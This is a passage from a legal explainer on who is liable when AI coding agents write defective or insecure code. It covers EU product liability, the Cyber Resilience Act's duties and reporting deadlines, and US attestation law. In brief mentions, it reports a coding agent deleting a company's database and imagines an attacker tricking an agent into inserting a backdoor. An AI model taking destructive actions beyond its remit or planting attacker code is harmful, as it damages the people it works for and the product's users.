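Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. The lawmakers' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

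Some products are so complex that a claimant would struggle to prove a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, even after seeing the company's evidence. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Lawmakers had AI partly in mind, and did not want claimants to have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

This rule for complex cases would probably not apply merely because an agent wrote the code, since an expert can still read and test the finished cut-off. It would matter more if the controller itself used machine learning to decide when to shut down the burner. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

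### Why the engineer's approval is no defence

The directive's fixed list of defences does not include having worked carefully, so even a much longer review would not have protected the company.

The defence for products that comply with legal requirements applies only if compliance itself caused the defect. Even if a law required a human to approve every safety function, obeying it would not have made the cut-off ignore a dead sensor.

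The company cannot reduce what it owes the tenant by blaming the employee who approved the code. Under the directive, the acts or omissions of a third party do not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The company also cannot use the controller's terms of sale to exclude its liability.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence is not available for defects in software or updates under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer retains control for as long as it can supply updates. The defence would therefore not cover the boiler controller, even though the agent rewrote its cut-off in February, a month after sales began. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needs to stay safe. The directive does not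 itself oblige companies to issue updates, but a company that stops issuing them may have to pay for the resulting damage.

The company's only remaining option would be the state-of-knowledge defence, which would require it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. The defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether anyone could have predicted what the agent would write, and a simple test with a disconnected sensor would have revealed this defect.

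Few software bugs seem likely to meet this standard, because an expert can usually find a bug once they know where to look. A security hole that depends on an entirely new method of attack is more likely to meet it, but the defence weakens if the method becomes known while the company can still update the product. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product if they have good public-interest reasons.

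### Why the employee is not the manufacturer

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes any person who develops a product. A literal reading could include an employee who writes or approves code. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and the boiler company, not its employee, sold the controller.

The directive does not mention employees, so this is an inference from its definitions and defences. It seems safe, because the alternative reading would make factory workers personally liable for every defective product they helped to make, even if they were not at fault. The tenant can still bring a fault-based claim against the employee under national law.

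Someone who works alone and sells an app is both the person who approves the agent's code and the manufacturer who must pay if it causes damage. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications specialist who builds software with Claude Code, plans to begin testing an app called RockerMail with other users in mid-December and would hold both roles if it went on sale.

A business that develops software for its own operations can be a manufacturer too. If a factory has an agent write the program for its gates, and a gate crushes a visitor's foot, the visitor may be able to claim compensation from the factory even though the factory never sold the program.

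### Other companies and open-source developers

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. heise online's *Software providers beware* points out that this includes companies whose software goes into someone else's product, even if they have no contract with the injured person. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a company that handles storage and shipping may be liable. A shop is liable only if the claimant cannot identify any of these companies and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

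The claimant can demand the full amount from any one of the liable companies, and the companies then divide the loss among themselves under national law.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. If the fault had been in a volunteer's free library for reading the temperature sensor, the tenant could not claim from the volunteer under the directive, but the boiler company would be liable for the library as part of its controller. Contributors do not lose the exemption by taking "full responsibility" for a patch under the Linux kernel's policy.

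The exemption does not apply to open-source software that a company supplies for a price or in exchange for personal data, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. heise online reports that the exact scope of the exemption is still under discussion. Januschewsky doubts that it covers a free tool on a company's website. That doubt is justified because a business can supply a product free of charge and still be acting commercially.

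### When the maker of the coding agent could be liable

A coding agent is software, so its maker is a manufacturer. The tenant could sue that maker without having used the agent, but would have to prove that the agent itself was defective. One bad cut-off hardly proves this, because people know that agents write bugs, and makers commonly tell customers to check the code. Such a warning cannot excuse a defective agent, but it is part of how the maker presents the product, so it affects what people are entitled to expect. The tenant would have a stronger case with evidence that the agent regularly left out basic safety checks.

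If a defective agent contributed to the burns, the boiler company's failure to notice the fault before approving the code would not reduce the liability of the agent's maker. The maker could still argue that the causal link between the defect and the burns was too weak, because the company itself had tested, approved and released the code.

The tenant could instead argue that the agent's code is a component of the controller and that the agent's maker produced it. The maker would reply that it supplied only a tool, like the seller of a lathe, who does not produce the parts a factory makes with it. It could add that its agent delivered source code, which is not a product. The maker's position seems stronger, but no court has ruled on this under the new directive. Even if the code counted as the maker's component, the maker would avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the boiler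 company's instructions or from the controller's design.

An AI provider is more likely to be liable when the finished product depends on its AI while running. If the controller asked a language model over the internet how hot to make the water, that service would be a component, and its provider could be liable for a dangerous answer. An agent's provider could also be liable if the agent did damage directly, for instance by deleting someone's family photos. PocketOS, the firm whose coding agent deleted its database in April 2026, would have had no claim under the directive, because it is a company and the data was for business use.

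A business that puts its own brand on another company's agent also counts as a manufacturer. An injured person could therefore claim compensation from that business without first finding out who built the agent.

### Germany is ready, but Austria is not

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the new product liability act on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. It takes effect on 9 December and is the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects its practical effects to become clear only after the first court decisions, especially decisions about which software faults justify compensation.

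Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its justice ministry sent parliament a draft on 23 October that would replace an act from 1988, and the public consultation ended on 12 November. The government had not introduced a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

A directive generally does not create duties for private companies until a country has written it into national law. Until Austria does so, its courts will have to apply the 1988 act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. Someone who receives less compensation because of the delay might be able to claim the difference from the Austrian state.

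Januschewsky advises Austrian developers to prepare as if the new law already applied. This is sensible because EU countries may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to. A developer in Vienna who sells an app in Germany also has to consider German law.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, where the rules still differ between EU countries. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system to produce a harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

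The proposal might not have helped much with code that an engineer had approved. According to one of its recitals, it did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the decision that caused the harm. A defendant could have argued that an engineer who reviewed and released an agent's code had made such a decision.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the plan. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call the charger innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

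Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. She had led Parliament's work on a package that weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for Directive 2024/2853 than for a new law, since the directive already puts AI systems and phone chargers under the same rules. But the directive does leave gaps, including purely financial loss, discrimination, and harm to companies. It may also not cover systems still in testing, if they have not yet reached the market or entered commercial use. Kokalari's reply does not address these gaps, because the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and does not give injured people a right to compensation. Whether the gaps justify another EU law is a political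 question, and fault-based national law already covers some of them.

### The tenant's claim in Germany

The tenant would sue the boiler company, whose name is on the controller, and could also sue the importer if the company is based outside the EU. Medical records and photographs would show the damage. These records and the date of the February update would probably make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure.

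The tenant may not need the company's records to prove the defect. An expert could run the same software version with the sensor disconnected. The tenant could also argue that a heating system that scalds someone in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect. The expert test is safer, because the company could answer the second argument by blaming the boiler or the plumbing for the heat.

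Burns from overheated water are typical of a failed cut-off, so the court would presume the causal link. The company could try to show that something else caused the accident, such as an installer who had bypassed the cut-off. Blaming the maker of the sensor would not help it much, because the cut-off was there to keep people safe when something went wrong, and a company remains fully liable to the injured person even if another company's faulty part contributed.

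None of the defences would help the company, because it controlled the update, an ordinary test would have exposed the fault, and no law required the cut-off to work as it did. The employee's approval would be irrelevant to this claim.

The company might still pay less if the tenant was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning light for days. Under the German bill, the tenant's carelessness could also reduce the landlord's compensation for the flat, because the bill treats the fault of whoever has physical control of damaged property as the owner's fault.

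If an intruder had used the controller's second fault, a security hole, to overheat the water, the tenant could still claim the full amount from the company. The tenant would have to prove that the hole made the controller less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

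## What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires of the company that ships the code

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, gives manufacturers duties before a product goes on sale and for years afterwards. Authorities can enforce these duties even if nobody has suffered harm, whereas product liability gives the tenant a claim only after the damage is done. The Act is about protection against attackers, so in the boiler case it mainly concerns the controller's second fault, the security hole that intruders used to send it commands. It is a regulation, so it applies directly throughout the EU, regardless of Austria's delay with the product liability directive.

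### What applies now and what applies later

The Act's duties start in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force, but companies have no duties yet |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the outside bodies that will assess some products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report attacks on their products |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the security requirements and the declaration of conformity |

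When the boiler company starts selling in January 2027, it only has to report. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products that reached the market before December 2027. The other duties will not apply to those older products unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The rules depend on when each unit first reaches the market, so two identical controllers can carry different duties if the company supplied one to a wholesaler in November 2027 and the other on 12 December.

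In the meantime, if the controller has Wi-Fi, it is subject to EU rules on radio equipment, which have required some protection of networks and personal data since August 2025.

Neither of the two main dates has changed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, a notice of 27 July 2026, repeats both, and in September Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave December 2027 for most obligations. The Commission's notice also mentions the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals from November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. It would let companies report incidents under several laws in one place, but it would not postpone this Act. A delay like the one the AI Act received would require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the regulation.

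### Products and manufacturers

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which means software and hardware that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. This includes phone apps, computer programs and the boiler controller. The manufacturer's online service counts as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. If tenants can turn up the heating from work, the Act covers the company's servers that relay the command, including any agent-written code on them. It does not cover the company's ordinary website. The Act also excludes products made only for defence, as well as medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own security rules.

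The manufacturer is again whoever markets the product under their own name, even if it is free. That includes a solo developer who sells an app, but not the employee who approved the boiler code.

An importer that sells the controller under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially, at least for the part the change affects. A heating firm that had an agent rewrite the controller's software and then sold the altered version could become responsible for the security of the whole device.

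### From risk assessment to CE marking

A manufacturer starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment. It covers how, where and for how long people will use the product, and what harm an attacker could do, including to users' health and safety. For the boiler controller, the assessment should include the risk of a stranger turning up the heat over the internet. The company has to use the results from planning through to maintenance, so it can't leave the assessment until just before launch.

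The assessment determines which of thirteen specific security requirements apply. Several bear directly on the boiler:

- The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market.
- It must keep out unauthorised users, for example with a login.
- It must protect commands and programs from manipulation.
- Its essential functions must stay available, even after an incident.
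- It must expose as few points of attack as possible.

The word "known" matters for agent-written code because agents often report what they left undone. Suppose an agent's description of a change mentions a test account without a password, and the company ships the product anyway. The Act does not define "known", but the company could hardly deny knowing about the account when its own employee approved the change with that description.

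The missing check for a dead sensor falls mostly under other product safety rules. Under the Act, a vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a sensor that wears out is not a cyber threat. But if an intruder could blank the temperature reading over the internet, the missing check would also be a vulnerability.

When a manufacturer uses components made by others, it must take care that they do not make the product insecure. The European Union suggests four checks: whether the component carries the CE marking, whether it gets regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it passes extra security tests. The manufacturer chooses among them according to the risk. Free open-source libraries need the same care as paid ones.

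The manufacturer then compiles technical documentation that describes the product's design, development and vulnerability handling, and includes the risk assessment and security test reports. The company must update the file during the support period and keep it available to authorities for at least ten years after the product reaches the market.

The next step is a conformity assessment of whether the product and the company's processes meet the requirements. The manufacturer can do this itself for most products.

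| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most products, probably including the boiler controller | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems, smart door locks | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
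| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one. Otherwise, as for class II |

The boiler controller does not appear to fall under the class I category of smart home products with security functions. Its examples are locks, cameras, baby monitors and alarms, whereas a temperature cut-off protects people from hot water rather than intruders. Nor does the controller become an "important" product merely because it contains one, such as an operating system.

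The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces the first standard supporting the Act. Following a standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption that its product complies, but only once the EU's Official Journal lists that standard.

In the most common form of outside examination, the examiner studies the documentation, inspects samples of critical parts and runs tests, but does not necessarily read the code. If the documentation has little detail on how the company checked an agent's work, the examiner can ask for more or refuse a certificate.

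### Who signs the declaration of conformity

If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the product and states that it meets the requirements. The form ends with "Signed for and on behalf of", followed by the place, the date, and the signatory's name, function and signature.

The person who signs the declaration therefore does so on behalf of the company. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance. The Act does not specify who in the company must sign. The signer could be a chief executive or a compliance manager who has no engineering licence and has not read any of the code. A manufacturer may also appoint a representative in the EU to draw up and sign the declaration on its behalf, but the manufacturer keeps the duty to design a secure product.

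Unlike an engineer's seal or a Linux sign-off, the declaration certifies that a product is secure enough to sell, and it commits the company, not the person who signs. Someone who knowingly signs a false declaration could still face criminal charges under national law, such as fraud.

After completing the declaration, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the product. For pure software, the marking can go on the declaration or on the product's website. On an ordinary product, the marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers may take it for an official seal of approval.

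### Handling vulnerabilities after the sale

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must match how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's useful life is shorter. Boilers often last fifteen years, so five years would probably be too short for their controllers.

During this period the company must fix vulnerabilities without delay, supply security updates free of charge, and publish information about what it has fixed. It needs an address where outsiders can report problems and a policy for responding to them. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in the product. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a library, the company can search the list to check whether its controllers contain that library.

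The company must also apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. This is the closest the general requirements come to mentioning code review. They do not require a human to read each change, so a company could argue that automated tools and review agents are enough if they are effective. An authority could answer that a review which keeps missing basic faults is not effective, whether a person or an agent carries it out.

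A later update is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. The manufacturer then has to check compliance again and may need a new conformity assessment. A fix that only closes a security hole normally does not count, but a new feature that accepts input from outside may. Agents produce so many changes that the substantial ones are harder to find. A company that merges fifty changes a day needs a way to identify those that may qualify, such as one that opens a new network connection.

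### The same duties whoever wrote the code

The Act's duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Its provisions on AI mainly cover products that are themselves high-risk AI systems. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* reaches the same conclusion about AI-written code. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in advising companies to verify every change, but its reading matches the Act's text.

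The Cyber Resilience Act does not require an engineer to approve code. It places duties on businesses in the supply chain and lets them decide who may release an update. It comes closest to regulating individual reviewers in one optional form of conformity assessment, in which an outside body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. A manufacturer that chooses this option must document management's responsibilities and powers and keep records of its staff's qualifications.

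However, a company that keeps producing the same product must take account of changes in its development process, and a switch from human programmers to agents looks like such a change. The company would be wise to update its risk assessment and its description of how it develops software, because a file that still describes two programmers checking each other's work would be misleading. Giving an authority misleading information in response to a request is a separate breach.

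### Whether agent-written code is a component

The Act does not settle whether an agent's code is the manufacturer's own work or a component from a third party. It defines a component as any software or hardware intended for integration into a larger system, which covers both. The duty of care in choosing components applies only to those "sourced from third parties".

The stronger argument is that agent-written code counts as the boiler company's own code rather than a third-party component. A company that has a product developed for it is still the manufacturer, and these 1,200 lines exist only because the boiler company asked for them. Nobody else sells or maintains them. The argument for treating them as a third-party component is that another company's model produced them, and the boiler company may understand them no better than a library it downloaded.

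Most of the suggested checks on components also make little sense for the agent's code. The code has no CE marking of its own and no update history, and no public database lists vulnerabilities in software that exists in only one product, so only the extra security tests can be applied. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component, but the agent's maker does not maintain the boiler's cut-off.

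If agent-written code counts as the company's own work, the company has to show that the code itself was secure enough, and showing that it chose a reputable agent does not satisfy the Act. Whether the code counts as the company's own work makes only a modest practical difference, because the finished product must meet the requirements either way and the duty to fix vulnerabilities covers every part of it.

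The agent's maker has separate duties for the agent. A coding agent that developers install on their computers is a product with digital elements, so a maker that sells it in the EU must protect it against attackers. This duty does not make the maker responsible for the security of the programs its customers write.

Libraries that an agent adds are clearly third-party components. An agent can add one with a single line in a long change, and an approver may miss it. Language models also sometimes suggest libraries that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The company should therefore compare its list of components before and after each change.

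If an agent copies code from an open-source library without recording the source, the bill of materials will not list that library. The company may later read a public warning about the library and wrongly conclude that its controllers are unaffected.

### Open-source developers and stewards

People who contribute code to an open-source project that is not under their responsibility have no duties under the Act. The rules for manufacturers also don't apply to the project if nobody makes money from supplying it. A volunteer who wrote the library that reads the boiler's temperature sensor has no duties to the authorities, but the boiler company must check the library before using it.

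The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Some foundations qualify, probably including the Linux Foundation. An individual volunteer cannot be a steward, however important their library is.

A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with authorities that ask for help reducing a risk. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it helps develop the software, and it must report severe incidents that affect the development systems it provides. It does not sign a declaration of conformity, may not use the CE marking and cannot be fined under the Act.

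It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, presents their duty alongside that of manufacturers, which began in September 2026. But the article that gives stewards their duties has no early start date, so a steward could argue that its reporting duty doesn't begin until December 2027.

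A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must also tell the maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written. Some maintainers may not take that code if an agent wrote it. QEMU, for example, declines AI-generated contributions. If the boiler company's agent fixed a vulnerability in QEMU, the company would still have to share the fix, but QEMU would not have to accept it, and a person might then have to rewrite it by hand.

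### Reporting the boiler intrusion

The company must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. If only a well-meaning researcher has found the vulnerability, the company does not have to report it. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, typically an attack on the manufacturer's development or update systems, such as an intruder slipping malicious code into an official update. An attacker who tricked the company's coding agent into adding a backdoor to the controller would probably cause one too.

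The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the event. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide also says that when the reporting platform opened in September 2026, it had no field for when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The company therefore needs to keep its own record of that time.

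This is how the deadlines would run for the boiler company, with invented dates in March 2027.

| Time | Event | The company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March, 17:00 | A customer complains that the heating turned itself up overnight | Look into it. No deadline is running yet |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | An engineer finds commands in the logs from a stranger who got past the login | Record the time, and start informing affected users |
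| Saturday 6 March, 10:00 | 24 hours have passed | Early warning due, with the EU countries where the company knows the controller is on sale |
| Monday 8 March, 10:00 | 72 hours have passed | Notification due, with the nature of the vulnerability and the attack, the company's response, and what users can do |
| Monday 8 March, 15:00 | The company blocks all remote commands on its servers | The 14 days for the final report arguably start |
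| Wednesday 10 March | The company releases an update that closes the hole | The 14 days start at the latest |
| Monday 22 March | 14 days after the block | Final report due on the cautious reading |
| Wednesday 24 March | 14 days after the update | Final report due on the more generous reading |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines include weekends. The final report has two possible due dates because the sources differ slightly in wording. ENISA and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting both count from when a "corrective measure" is available. The Act counts from when a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and a temporary block on remote commands mitigates the problem. The company would be safer using the earlier date.

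The final report describes the vulnerability, its severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and the fix. For a severe incident, the final report would be due one month after the 72-hour notification and would have to give the likely root cause. Neither report has to name the person who approved the code.

The company files each report once, on ENISA's platform. The report goes to a national computer emergency team and, normally, to ENISA at the same time. A company that makes its security decisions in Germany reports to the German team. A company with no base in the EU reports to the team in its authorised representative's country or, if it has no representative, in its importer's country. The receiving team passes the report on to the other countries where the product is on sale, but it can temporarily withhold details if sharing them would help attackers. Filing a report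 does not in itself increase the company's liability, though the tenant might seek a copy as evidence in a compensation claim.

The Act leaves a gap in the boiler case, because its duty to fix vulnerabilities does not apply to controllers that reached the market before December 2027. The final report is due only after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so if the company did nothing, the report would never be due. The company would still have to warn its users, and the risk of paying compensation gives it a strong reason to fix the vulnerability.

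### Fines

EU countries set the penalties, up to maximums under EU law. The maximum for each type of breach is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Breaking the essential security requirements, or the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting | €15 million or 2.5% |
| Breaking certain other duties, including those on the declaration, the CE marking and the technical documentation | €10 million or 2% |
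| Giving authorities or assessment bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €5 million or 1% |

For the gravest breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €600 million. A boiler company with a turnover of €40 million would face a maximum of €15 million, although 2.5% of its turnover is €1 million. Authorities must keep the actual fine proportionate and consider the gravity and duration of the breach and the size of the company. They cannot fine small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but this exemption does not cover the later reports.

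An authority probably could not use these powers over a reporting deadline missed in March 2027. The article on fines, like the one on stewards, has no early start date, so as worded it applies only from December 2027. A national law might provide similar powers before then.

From December 2027, authorities will be able to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an insecure product, which could cost more than a fine. They will also be able to buy products under cover to test them. Consumer organisations will be able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers.

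The employee who approves the code does not face these fines, because the duties are the company's. A self-employed developer is the manufacturer and can be fined, but the authority should take their income into account.

### Records that help to show compliance

An authority can ask a manufacturer for everything needed to show that its product complies. Evidence of careful work helps the manufacturer more here than in a strict liability claim, because the Act requires security appropriate to the risks, not a product without faults. A vulnerability that nobody knew about at the time of sale does not by itself prove a breach.

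The Act does not list review records by name, but these would help the boiler company:

- the risk assessment, with a note of which changes led the company to update it
- the instruction given to the agent, which shows whether anyone asked for a login check on remote commands
- security test results for the exact version released, including attempts to send commands without logging in
- the reviewer's questions about security and the answers they received
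- the list of components before and after the change, with the checks on anything new
- a short explanation of why the change was or was not a substantial modification
- a log of reported vulnerabilities, with the time at which the company became sure of each one

An approval alone shows that somebody accepted the change, but not that they considered possible attacks or that the login worked. If the company submitted only the approval of the 1,200 lines, the authority could tell that the review took at most eleven minutes, but little else.

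The manager who signs the declaration of conformity will rarely have read the code, so they rely on the technical file, and the people who compile the file rely on whoever reviewed each change. If those reviewers recorded only their approval, the manager has no good way to find out whether the declaration is true before signing it.

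## Secure-development attestations to the US government

A US agency that buys software can ask the company for a signed attestation that it followed certain secure-development practices, whereas the EU declaration of conformity is about the product. From 2024 until January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain an attestation before using most commercial software, but they can now choose whether to ask for one. A company that gives a false attestation may have to pay three times what the government lost, and the person who signed it can go to prison if they knew it was false.

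### From the SolarWinds attack to a common form

In 2019, intruders broke into the systems of the software company SolarWinds, and in 2020 they hid malicious code in an update to its network-management program. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the update. Code review would not have stopped the attack, because the intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds' systems were turning source code into the finished program.

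In May 2021, President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, which directed the standards agency NIST to publish guidance on secure development and the White House budget office (OMB) to require federal agencies to comply with it. NIST's guidance was the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which has no penalties of its own and lists recommended practices that companies can adapt to their own risks.

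OMB gave the framework some force with memo M-22-18 of September 2022, which allowed agencies to use a company's software only if the company had first attested to practices from the framework. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the memo counted firmware and products containing software as software, which would include a boiler controller. A second memo, M-23-16 of June 2023, clarified that the duty to attest applied to the producer of the finished product. In March 2024, OMB and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA released an attestation form for all agencies.

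Nobody in government had to check whether the attestations were true. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a plan under which companies would send CISA evidence for their attestations, and officials could refer attestations that failed the check to the Justice Department. President Trump cancelled the plan that June but left the 2021 order in place.

### What companies declared

A person signing the form attested, to the best of their knowledge, that the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set them out:

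- The company protects the systems on which it develops and builds software. Among other things, it keeps them separate, logs access, requires more than a password to log in, and watches for intrusions.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its own code and outside components trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes.
- It keeps records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
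- It checks for vulnerabilities before every release, again with automated tools or comparable processes. It also has a policy for fixing what it finds and a way for outsiders to report problems.

The attestation form is most detailed about protecting development systems, which makes sense after the SolarWinds attack. A company could sign it truthfully even if no person had read its code.

The signer had to be the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. Earlier drafts accepted only the chief executive or chief operating officer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. Nobody had to sign if the company attached a report from an approved outside assessor. A company that could not attest to a practice could explain how it reduced the risk and submit a plan for improvement, but the agency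 then needed an extension or a waiver from OMB.

An attestation also covers later versions of the product until the company tells the agency that it no longer follows the practices. A company that signed while people were writing its code could therefore switch to agents without signing again. But the signer declares that the company documents and limits tools that create undue risk in its development environment. A coding agent runs in that environment, and one that can read passwords or start a release without permission is probably such a tool.

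CISA's appendix links the declarations to tasks in version 1.1 of the framework, citing at least one task from 17 of the 19 practices. One of the two missing practices is to define everyone's role in development and train them for it. The other is to identify the risks the software will face and decide how its design will address them. These two practices are the most relevant to the boiler company, which let an employee approve a safety function alone and apparently never considered what a stranger could do with remote commands.

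### The framework's practice on code review

The practice on code review, PW.7, has two tasks. The company first decides whether to have a person look directly at the code (code review), use tools to look for problems (code analysis), or both. It then does so according to its own secure coding standards, and records the issues found and the recommended fixes.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how to follow PW.7, such as using review checklists, having experts search for backdoors, and having a person go through a tool's findings. None of these is compulsory, so a company can follow PW.7 by relying entirely on a scanner. A company that chooses human review has to carry it out according to its coding standards, and an approver who only glances at the code has not done that.

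The framework also has a practice on writing code, PW.5, whose examples include validating all inputs and handling errors gracefully. A programmer or agent that followed either example would have made the boiler's cut-off handle a missing temperature reading.

Version 1.2 of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* is a draft from December 2025, and NIST's page for the framework lists version 1.1 as final. The draft adds two practices, one for improving the development process over time and one for delivering updates reliably. Its list of changes mentions neither PW.7 nor AI. One reworded example suggests that a senior executive or a leadership team should be accountable for releasing software. If a company followed it, the engineer who approved the code would not be the only one responsible for a bad release.

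NIST had already published a supplement on AI, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The supplement does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because NIST assumes that developers should evaluate all code for vulnerabilities before using it. It is meant for organisations that develop AI models or build them into other software, so it is not aimed at the boiler company, which only uses an agent to write an ordinary program.

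Holding all code to the same standard is reasonable, but many developers do not do the checking that NIST assumes. In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Villa, a lawyer at the toolmaker Sonar, cites a survey in which only 48% of developers consistently verified AI-generated code before committing it. He argues that the framework was designed for developers who can learn secure habits and who write code at a pace their colleagues can follow. He wants testing, plus either code review or analysis, to become mandatory when AI writes the code, and he does not think a model should certify its own work.

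Villa's employer would profit from such a rule, but his argument against self-certification is sound, because an agent checking its own code is likely to repeat its oversights. The rule would not necessarily lead people to read more of the code, though, because Villa expects automated tools to do much of the checking.

### How a false attestation creates liability

The common form warns that wilfully giving false or misleading information may violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the federal law on false statements, which normally carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the statement was false and that it could have influenced the government's decision, but not that anyone paid money because of it. A chief executive who honestly but wrongly believed that the company scanned every release has not committed this crime.

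The False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, is a bigger risk for the company. An attestation is not itself a request for payment, but if a company won a contract by lying about its security, the government can argue that every invoice under that contract was a false claim.

The False Claims Act is a civil law, so the government only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. It must prove that the company acted "knowingly", which the Act defines to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A chief executive who suspects that the engineers have stopped scanning, and signs the attestation without asking them, could make the company liable even if the attestation says "to the best of my knowledge".

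The false statement must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that billed for treatment by unlicensed and unsupervised staff, the Supreme Court called this a demanding test. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself prove that it mattered. If an agency knows that a supplier is breaking a rule and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the rule did not matter to the agency.

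A company that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Suppose an agency paid $80,000 for boiler controllers that a court found worthless to the agency, and the company had billed for them in ten invoices, each a false claim. Triple damages would be $240,000, and the ten penalties would add $140,000 to $290,000, for a total of $380,000 to $530,000. If the controllers were worth something despite the false statement, the damages would be lower, but the penalties would not change.

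Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Many of these whistleblowers are employees, because outsiders rarely know whether a company follows the practices it attested to.

### Two cybersecurity settlements

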